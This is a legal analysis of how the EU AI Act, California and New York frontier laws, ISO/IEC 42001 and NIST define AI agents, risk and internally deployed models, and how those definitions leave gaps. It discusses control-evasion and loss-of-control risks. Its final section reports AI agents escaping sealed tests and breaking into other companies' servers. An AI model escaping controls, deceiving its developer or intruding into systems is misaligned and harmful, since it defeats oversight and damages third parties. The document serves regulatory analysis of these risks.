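The company that runs the register did not develop B's agent and does not use or resell it, so it is not the agent's provider, deployer, importer or distributor. Nannini and colleagues conclude that such tool operators "fall almost entirely outside" the Act's categories. However, an operator whose tool is itself an AI system could be a provider in its own right. Data protection law may also apply to the register.

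The voluntary documents at least address these tool operators. NIST calls them "third-party entities" and expects organisations to manage the risks they bring, and ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers. Neither document puts any duty on the operators themselves.

#### Can a contract close the gap?

Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, answers this concern well. It covers suppliers of tools and services as well as AI models and systems, and Schnurr reads it as applying to any third party that supplies them, even one with no other role under the Act. Tools that the supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but he points out that free web services usually have no such licence.

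On this view, every duty is still assigned to someone. B remains responsible to the authorities for the whole agent, and if the register's operator will not sign an agreement, B should not connect the agent to the register. B can give the agent a fixed list of tools whose operators have signed, and enforce the list in the software around the model so that the model cannot use any other tools. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions this way.

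This works for the register and the calendar service, which B chooses in advance. Nannini and colleagues are more concerned with agents that find new tools while running. When B assessed the agent, it could not have signed a contract with a company it had not heard of, and the agent may already have stopped using the tools described in B's conformity assessment. Schnurr sees the same difficulty with web services, whose operators may not know that a high-risk system is using their service.

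Web search is a difficult case because an agent may read hundreds of sites, and B cannot sign an agreement with each one. The Act's definition of "input data" may solve this, since it includes data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce its output. B could treat the pages its agent reads as input data, which it must handle safely, and sign an agreement only with the search company. This reading seems sensible, but Article 25(4) does not specify how to distinguish a service from data.

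The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help B negotiate with large suppliers. Schnurr warns that if suppliers find the duty to share information uncertain or excessive, they may stop serving high-risk customers. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper, and the risk he describes is plausible.

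It also matters whether regulators can punish a supplier that refuses to cooperate. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to GPAI model providers and make breaches punishable. The final text of Article 25(4) names AI models, which helps B in its dealings with A but does not solve the problem of tools that B's agent discovers for itself.

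Under the Act, B must therefore either limit a high-risk agent to known tools or take on a duty it may be unable to perform. Most agents, such as those that book holidays or answer customers' questions, are not high-risk, so Article 25(4) does not apply to them. Their providers need no written agreement with the companies whose tools the agents call, and those companies have no duty under the article to help the providers.

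## Do the texts mean the same thing by "risk"?

The texts define "risk" differently, and these differences matter more than those over "AI system". ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The frontier laws in California and New York cover "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company can therefore rate an event as serious under one text and correctly leave it out of its assessment under another.

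### The definitions side by side

| Text | What the term means | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO 31073, "risk" | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | Depends on the objectives the organisation has set |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, "risk" | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Users of a product and others it may affect |
| NIST framework, "risk" | Probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | People, organisations, society and the environment |
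| AI Act, Article 3(2), "risk" | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Not stated in the definition |
| AI Act, Article 3(65), "systemic risk" | Large-scale harm specific to the most advanced GPAI models | The EU's market, public and society |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable and material risk of harm above a set size from a frontier model | More than 50 people, or owners of property |

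ISO 31000 is a general guide to risk management, and ISO 31073 is its companion vocabulary. Their definition covers good effects as well as bad ones, whereas the AI Act's covers only harm. The chance that Company B's recruitment tool will sell better than expected is a risk in ISO's sense but not in the Act's.

ISO also has a definition of risk that is nearly identical to the Act's. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes it from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product safety standards rely. The definitions therefore differ between organisational risk management and product safety, and ISO writes standards for both.

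NIST's framework draws on both traditions. Like ISO 31000, it allows for good consequences, but it bases negative risk on how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. It counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to the organisation.

The AI Act does not define "harm", which makes its definition of risk harder to apply. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the definition's quantitative formula with the abstract rights the Act protects, such as human dignity. B can estimate how often its tool wrongly rejects qualified older applicants, but it has no obvious scale for how severely each rejection interferes with a fundamental right, so two careful providers could reach different scores from the same data.

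### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and their customers. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss.

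California's legislature chose numbers. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

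- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes information that someone could find in substantially similar form without a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

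The New York State Senate text shows that New York's current law has the same limits, kinds of conduct and exclusions. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendment replaced an earlier term with "catastrophic risk". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the Illinois law mirrors the other two and targets similar large-scale harms.

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the limit at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final act lowered the figure to 50, so it covers more risks.

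Neither state's legislature specified a probability, so a developer has to decide for itself how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material".

Some invented figures show how far the definitions can diverge. Suppose Developer A's model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and its poor medical advice also causes five separate deaths a year. Multiplying probability by deaths gives

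- attack: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year
- medical advice: 5 expected deaths a year.

The medical advice is fifty times worse in terms of expected deaths. Article 3(2) refers only to a "combination" of probability and severity, so a provider does not have to multiply them and could give extra weight to the rare disaster.

In California, the medical advice could never be a catastrophic risk, because the deaths come from separate incidents and bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. It is probably not a systemic risk in the EU either, since less advanced models also give bad advice. The attack could qualify under both laws, but in California only if the model is above the compute threshold. These exclusions seem deliberate, because the legislators wrote the frontier rules for rare, very large harms and left ordinary harms to other laws.

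### Whose risk does a company manage?

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management requirement partly because of the word "risk". Nannini and colleagues explain the objection by arguing that a company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risk to itself, and EN 18286, the European standard, to manage risk to people outside it. They call these "different accountability structures". In their view, an annex that matches the clauses of the two standards cannot resolve this difference unless its drafters treat it as substantive.

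The Commission's in-house research body had already made a similar point in the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and saw "fundamental differences" between this and addressing risks to individuals. It suggested that European drafters could learn from product safety standards, but would have to add fundamental rights, which those standards do not normally cover. (The two sources are not fully independent, since Nannini and colleagues cite the centre's work.)

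ISO's wording gives the argument some support. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the ISO 31000 definition of risk management, which covers activities "to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk".

#### The reply from impact assessments

However, as Dhiman points out, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of an AI system's potential impact on individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on how to do one. The organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment, which must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation itself.

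This reply shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is not only about risk to the organisation, but the standard and the Act may still hold companies to account differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company identifies risks that could help or hinder its own AI objectives and sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

Suppose B finds that its tool rejects qualified applicants over 55 slightly more often than younger ones. Its impact assessment should record this. B might then decide under its own criteria that the effect is small enough to accept, and its ISO auditor would mainly check whether B had followed a sound process. Article 9 of the Act, which sets risk management duties for high-risk systems, requires B to reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. B first judges what is acceptable, but a national authority can disagree and require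 changes.

B could voluntarily remove much of the difference by making fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, since ISO's definition of risk does not restrict whose interests an objective can serve. But an outsider cannot tell from the certificate alone whether B has done so. The gap is a lack of evidence, and Nannini and colleagues are right that an annex cannot close it.

An impact assessment can also miss some of the people affected. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that delegates work to other agents. The assessment of the main agent may leave out people affected only by the other agents, and ISO/IEC 42005 has no method for tracing them.

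#### The missing European standard

Europe has already adopted one ISO document on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI. CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) provides guidance for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. The "EN" prefix marks it as a European standard, but does not make it a harmonised one. The Joint Research Centre notes that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, so B would not gain that presumption by following this one.

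JTC 21 is writing a separate standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. The standard must cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. Nannini and colleagues mention more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft.

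Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) wrote in October, in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, that the full set of harmonised standards had still not appeared. They instead used ISO documents, which they considered strong candidates for harmonisation, to build a machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI risks. That seems optimistic for the ISO documents on risk, given the Commission's reasons for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001.

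### "High-risk" as a legal list

The AI Act defines "risk" as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but a provider determines whether its system is "high-risk" by checking whether it falls into a listed category, without calculating either. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

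Under the NIST framework, by contrast, an organisation studies a system in its setting and measures the risk. ISO/IEC 42001 also relies on the organisation's own assessment. Dhiman therefore concludes that a system can be high-risk under EU law while a NIST-style measurement shows little remaining risk, or the reverse.

Both mismatches are easy to find. If Employer C used B's tool for two vacancies a year and had a manager read every application, the measured risk could be low, but the tool would still be legally high-risk. A general chatbot that could help someone make a weapon is not legally high-risk, because weapon design is neither a listed use nor the chatbot's purpose. Its model may still be subject to the systemic-risk rules.

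#### What the draft guidelines add

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk and that the provider must assess this purpose before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Human involvement does not change the classification, so B cannot avoid it by requiring a recruiter to make the final decision.

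The list has some flexibility. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. B's tool would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by suitability is profiling. The Commission can also amend the list in Annex III without new legislation.

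These guidelines did not appear to be final as of early December 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Like the Commission's other guidelines, the final version will not bind the courts.

#### Is a list or a measurement better?

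Dhiman cites scholars who criticise the Act's categories as static and insensitive to how much harm a system does in its actual setting. The criticism is reasonable, but a list, like a compute threshold, has the advantage that a company can apply it in advance and cannot change the result by giving itself a good score.

Dhiman recommends that companies record the legal category, the NIST measurement and the ISO assessment separately and never average them. In his credit-scoring example, the lender keeps the "high-risk" label whatever its own tests show. This seems right and takes little extra work. But a company that looked only at the legal list might stop measuring risks from products that are not on it.

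### The systemic risks in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but leaves the details open. The GPAI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, fills in many of them. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

| Risk | What signatories assess |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain |
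| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to privacy and democratic processes. Signatories then check each candidate risk against the elements of the Act's definition, so a risk that does not depend on high-impact capabilities can be excluded.

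Three of the four named risks resemble the kinds of conduct in California's definition, but the fourth, harmful manipulation, has no equivalent there. If a model helped someone mislead millions of voters without killing anyone or damaging property, a signatory would have to consider that risk in Europe, but it would not be a catastrophic risk in California.

Naming four risks also keeps the task manageable. Golpayegani and colleagues cite an MIT project that collected 1,725 AI risks from 74 existing frameworks. No developer could study all of them in depth before every release.

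The Code does not set an acceptable level for these risks. Signatories set their own criteria, largely as tiers of model capability, and must use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that the current rules leave providers considerable discretion. Providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so regulators struggle to compare one company's evaluation of biological risk with another's. GovAI recommends a standard reporting format and says some of its proposals would need new guidance or a revised Code.

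### One entry in A's risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, how serious they are and who is responsible for them. Suppose A adds the entry "Our released model gives a user meaningful help towards a biological weapon." The model took 6×10^25 FLOP to train, and A sells access to it in Europe and the United States.

| Text | What A scores | For whom | Does a duty follow for this model? |
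|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect on A's objectives, with the results of the impact assessment | A, individuals and society | Only if A has committed itself to the standard |
| NIST framework | Likelihood and size of the harm | Possible victims, A and society | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Nothing, since a general chatbot is not on the list | – | No |
| AI Act, systemic risk | How far the model makes an attack easier or worse | The public in the EU | Yes, to assess and mitigate the risk |
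| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nothing, since the model is below 10^26 | – | No |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, A might rate the event as rare but disastrous, because it could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. In its impact assessment, A also considers the people an attack would kill. A then uses its own criteria to decide what to do.

NIST's generative AI profile lists suggested actions for this risk. The main framework also advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. A breaks no law by ignoring that advice.

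EU law gives A the clearest duty. If A has signed the Code, it must assess the risk even if it believes an attack is very unlikely, and it must assign responsibility for the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that signatories have to allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, so a register with one name beside each risk would probably not be enough.

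Article 9 requires B, whose recruitment tool runs on A's model, to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Recruiters are unlikely to use a CV-ranking tool to design a pathogen, so B can reasonably record that risk in one line of its file and limit the tool's output to rankings and short explanations.

The entry does not belong in A's California assessments, even if the test results are alarming, because the model is not a frontier model. If further training takes the model above 10^26 operations, the risk could count as catastrophic. A would then have to determine whether the help is "expert-level", whether similar information is publicly available elsewhere, and whether more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. A model that only repeats a textbook would not qualify. In Europe, A would also compare the model's help with what people can already find, but the Code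 has no fixed number of victims.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements has the same limit. It covers statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, so a false reassurance about the released model would not breach the ban, though it might breach consumer protection law.

SB 53 put California's whistleblower rules in a separate chapter of the state's Labor Code, which has its own definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition refers to foundation models and has no compute threshold. A's released model is a foundation model, and A is a frontier developer because of its in-house model. A therefore may not retaliate against a member of its safety team who has reasonable cause to believe that the released model poses a specific and substantial danger of this kind and tells the attorney general. The wording may be left over from the earlier draft of SB 53 that the Assembly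 analysed, which also referred to foundation models. But the chapter's title refers to "AI Foundation Models" too, which suggests that the legislature meant to protect these employees more broadly.

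## What applies to a model that its developer uses but does not release?

California's SB 53 covers a large developer's unreleased frontier models, because some of its duties apply to internal use. Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models is disputed. Its duties for general-purpose AI models depend on whether the developer has placed the model "on the market", which the European Commission takes to include some uses inside a company. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an unreleased model only if the developer includes it in the scope of its management system. The NIST framework recommends managing the model's risks but requires nothing.

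Researchers call this practice internal deployment. Some models, like Developer A's, are never released, but internal deployment is often a stage before release. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites the AI evaluator METR, which reported in May 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

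A model used only in-house can still be dangerous. Pistillo mainly worries that developers will use their best models to design and train better ones, and that capabilities will then grow faster than people can check them.

### The words that decide

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, but for GPAI models it lists only placing on the market. Article 3 defines these terms.

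| Term | Meaning | Used in Article 2(1)(a) for |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying a system or GPAI model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | – |
| Placing on the market | Making it available on the EU market for the first time | Systems and GPAI models |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union" | Systems only |

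The words "own use" bring many in-house systems under the Act. If Company B had built its recruitment tool only to hire staff for its own office in Paris, it would still be the provider of a high-risk system. It would also be a deployer, because it would be using the system at work in the EU.

A model on its own is not a system, so the words "own use" do not directly settle the position of A's in-house model.

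### Does internal use place a model on the market?

Article 2 of the EU AI Act uses "putting into service" for AI systems but not for models, which suggests that a developer that only uses its own model has no model duties. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Recital 97 applies the model duties "once" a model is on the market.

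Pistillo sets out this case to test it. He also cites the legal scholars Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who describe the GPAI duties as a "light" version of those for systems, which would make a narrower scope less surprising. Some of the duties also make little sense for an in-house model. For example, A would have to prepare information for companies that build on the model, even though no companies do.

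Pistillo offers two replies. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition covers supply for use as well as for distribution, including free supply. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation treats a trader's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity. If the AI Act works the same way, A places the model on the market when it gives its EU staff access. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The reading also fits poorly with the word "supply", which normally involves two parties.

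Pistillo finds the second reply more persuasive. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own GPAI model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model needs an interface, tools and permissions before it can write software or run experiments, so almost any useful internal deployment involves a system. He adds that, under the opposite view, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not the more capable ones built on GPAI models.

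#### The exception in Recital 97

Recital 97 contains another sentence, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It says that the model duties should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as two conditions hold:

- the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties
- they do not affect the rights of natural persons.

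The words "in any case" suggest that this exception overrides the rule about building a model into a system. If so, putting a model into an in-house tool is not enough to trigger the model duties.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines state the exception in reverse. They list internal use of a model as an example of placing it on the market, if the process is essential to something the company provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support his broad reading, but he quotes only the words "internal processes", without the conditions. With the conditions included, the example supports a middle position in which some internal uses count and others do not.

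The Commission's test seems the best reading, because it gives effect to both parts of the recital. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that AI they keep in-house is outside the Act. But the test's legal basis is weak, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Digital Omnibus does not seem to have helped, since none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects these definitions.

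The Commission has not explained what makes a process "essential". A model that summarises minutes for A's finance team is clearly not essential to A's products, while one that generates a product's training data probably is. A model that suggests small corrections to software is a borderline case.

The condition on rights is easier to apply. If A used its in-house model to decide which of its Dublin employees to promote, this would affect their rights, so the model duties would apply on top of the high-risk rules for the system.

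### The research exemptions

The Act has two exemptions for research, and a developer might hope that either would cover a model that helps to build other models.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has built and used specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a model that is also used for anything else does not qualify. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act, and it mentions "product-oriented" research separately. Using a model to improve a commercial model may therefore not count as scientific research.

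The Act does not define either kind of research. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. He draws two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose.

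Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would count as scientific under both tests. So would training a model to study how it works inside. Finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently for training would be product-oriented.

Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. CERN's particle accelerator is clearly scientific and operates on an enormous scale, so scale alone cannot determine whether work counts as scientific research. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a general discovery about how models learn may later improve a product. Scientific research has a much broader meaning under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. A developer whose model did only AI research could rely on that meaning, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

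Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. It does not exempt work done by a model. While A is training a successor to its in-house model, the exemption may cover the successor. It does not cover the in-house model that helps to train it, because A is already using that model. Pistillo adds that it is unclear whether the exemption covers every stage of development, from early experiments to final safety training.

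### Duties before release

If a developer intends to sell a model in the EU, some of its duties start before the sale, including notifying the Commission and, from the main pre-training run onwards, assessing systemic risk.

Under the GPAI Code of Practice, signatories may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. Signatories must also consider whether a model can automate AI research, which the Code lists as a source of systemic risk. If a signatory uses a new model internally for some months before releasing it, the Code's commitments cover those months too.

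A developer may not have to notify the AI Office of a systemic-risk model that it never intends to sell, because the European Commission's General FAQ asks providers to give notice of such models "to be placed on the EU market". But under the Commission's own test, A could place the model on the market just by using it for an essential process. A would therefore have to work out its plans for the model before training it, when it may not know how useful the model will be.

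The Code does not solve this, because signing it cannot bring a model under the Act. The Commission may still learn something about in-house models from a signatory's report on a model it releases. That report must describe in general terms how the signatory intends to develop the released model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. If A has signed the Code and plans to use its in-house model to improve its released one, it must mention this even if the Act does not cover the in-house model.

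### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, which avoids the question of whether a model is on the market. A's published safety framework must describe how A assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how A reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally".

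A regularly sends the state confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments, so the public will see A's general approach but not its findings on a particular model.

The duty to report critical safety incidents also applies to models used only in-house. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That could happen before anyone outside the company has used the model.

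SB 53 does not define "internal use", so developers have to decide for themselves whether it includes, for example, automated testing during training. The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to A's use of the model to choose whom to promote.

The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A laboratory with revenue of $400 million that kept a frontier model entirely in-house would have to report critical incidents, but its revenue would exempt it from the framework and summaries. It would not need a transparency report either, because it had not deployed the model. It would therefore not have to tell anyone how it managed the model's risks. The revenue limit is deliberate, but it is harder to justify for internal use, since the danger of an in-house model does not depend on the company's sales.

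A can expect similar duties in New York from January 2027. The RAISE Act applies if A operates the model in the state, and having engineers use the in-house model at a New York office would probably count, even if A had no other connection with the state.

### ISO certificates and the NIST life cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it, so it can cover an in-house model. But each organisation sets the scope of its own management system. It must consider its circumstances and the expectations of those affected, and document the scope it chooses. A could limit the scope to the products it sells and leave out its research division.

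The standard is voluntary and allows a company to start with part of its business, so this is not a loophole in the usual sense. It matters when a customer or regulator takes the certificate as evidence about the whole company. Anyone relying on the certificate should read the scope statement and ask about models in internal use. An auditor might also question a scope that included A's products but left out the model that writes their code.

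The NIST framework has no certificate whose scope a developer could limit. It recommends managing risk throughout an AI system's life cycle, starting with planning and design rather than release to customers. It advises organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to decide whether development, as well as deployment, should proceed. An organisation following this advice would list its in-house models and assess them during training. A could leave its in-house models out of the inventory and assessments without breaking any law, unless it had promised otherwise in its SB 53 framework.

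### A's in-house model, text by text

Developer A trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and never sells access to it. A runs the model as an AI agent that writes code for A's products, some of which A sells in the EU. The agent also trains the model's successor, partly by generating training data.

The agent and the model need separate answers, because the Act treats the agent as a system, distinct from the model it runs on.

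For the system, it matters where A uses it. If engineers in A's Dublin office use the agent, A has put it into service for its own use in the EU. This has little practical effect because writing software is not a high-risk use, and the AI Act sets no obligations for minimal-risk systems, according to a European Commission FAQ. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may apply if an agent's code goes into such products.

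If only engineers in California use the agent, A has not put it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems outside the EU whose output "is used in the Union", and code inside a product sold in the EU might count as output. That would bring the system under the Act, but Article 2(1)(c) alone probably does not trigger the model duties, because the rule in Recital 97 on building a model into a system applies only if the system is on the market or in service.

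For the model, the main question is whether A's internal processes are essential for its products.

- *Writing code.* If the agent writes most of the code in A's products, A would struggle to argue that it is not essential. If engineers only consult it now and then, A has a better case.
- *Training the successor.* While the successor is still in development, A is not yet providing it to anyone. Once A starts selling it, the data that the in-house model generated for its training look essential to a product.

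The in-house model could therefore come under the Act on the day A releases a different model. A could not rely on the research exemptions, because the in-house model also writes product code and A is already using it.

If the Act covers the model, A has all the duties for models with systemic risk, because the model is far above the EU's compute threshold. The Commission may struggle to enforce these duties, since a model without outside users produces no customer complaints and no public test results.

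| Text | Deciding words | Result for A's in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for systems | "Own use in the Union" | Applies to the agent if EU staff use it, but with almost no duties |
| AI Act, rules for GPAI models | "Placing on the market", read to include essential internal processes | Probably applies because of the product code; a court could disagree |
| GPAI Code of Practice | The Act's definitions | Commitments apply if A has signed and the Act covers the model |
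| SB 53 | "Internal use" | Framework, regular summaries and incident reports; no transparency report |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Develop, deploy or operate in New York | Similar duties if A does any of these there |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The scope A has chosen | Requirements apply only if A has included the model |
| NIST framework | The whole life cycle | Recommends managing the risks from planning onwards; nothing binding |

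If A stopped using the model for product code and sold nothing trained with its help, the EU's model duties would probably no longer apply, provided the model's work did not affect anyone's rights. California would still require A to manage and report on catastrophic risk from any remaining internal use.

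## Has any developer been shown to fall through these gaps?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had announced no finding that a developer had escaped or broken the AI Act because of a definition. It had been able to enforce the rules for GPAI models for only four months, and had mostly used that time to ask questions. But two disputes have begun. One is about whether the Act covers AI agents that broke out of their developers' tests and into other organisations' computers, which depends largely on the meaning of "placing on the market". The other is about which incidents OpenAI had to report, which depends on the meaning of "serious incident".

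Most of the possible gaps that lawyers and researchers have identified come from comparing the texts of standards and laws. Showing that a gap exists in practice also requires an actual case involving a developer, and a regulator or court that has to decide whether the definition applies.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office had no power to enforce GPAI providers' duties during the first year those duties applied (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU.

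Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models

- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
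- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

It also wrote about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The reported questions are about how companies carry out their duties, not whether they have any. Mätzler says the AI Office expects providers to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the criteria for GPAI and systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their Article 55 duties. A developer that wrongly decided its model was outside the Act might therefore have received no questions about it.

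A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine. Stan notes that refusing to answer is punishable in itself, so the Commission could fine a company without first proving that its model was unsafe.

### Agents that escaped from tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed testing environment. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The models got into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, by combining stolen passwords with software flaws that nobody had known about.

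Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the test.

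The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so the main dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report, reports that he also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an agent is put into service by escaping.

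The Commission thinks the Act can apply, but it has given different reasons at different times.

| Commission's position | Given to | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model, including testing, might count as placing it on the market | MLex (2026), September | The Act exempts testing before a model is on the market |
| Systemic-risk duties run from the start of pre-training until the model's retirement | Soares, September | The Act must cover the model in the first place |
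| The Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market | Euronews, October (an anonymous official) | "Placing on the market" means supplying a model, and nobody supplied this one |

The October position is the easiest to defend as policy. Euronews reported that the Commission compares an escaped model to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Act's wording gives the position less support. Impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk but does not determine which models the Act covers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, although an accidental break-in is hard to describe as a test.

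Suppose A's in-house model escapes during a security test and damages only a company in Nevada that has no European customers. The official's position would not cover this, but the September position on internal use might, because A probably placed the model on the market before the test by using it to write product code.

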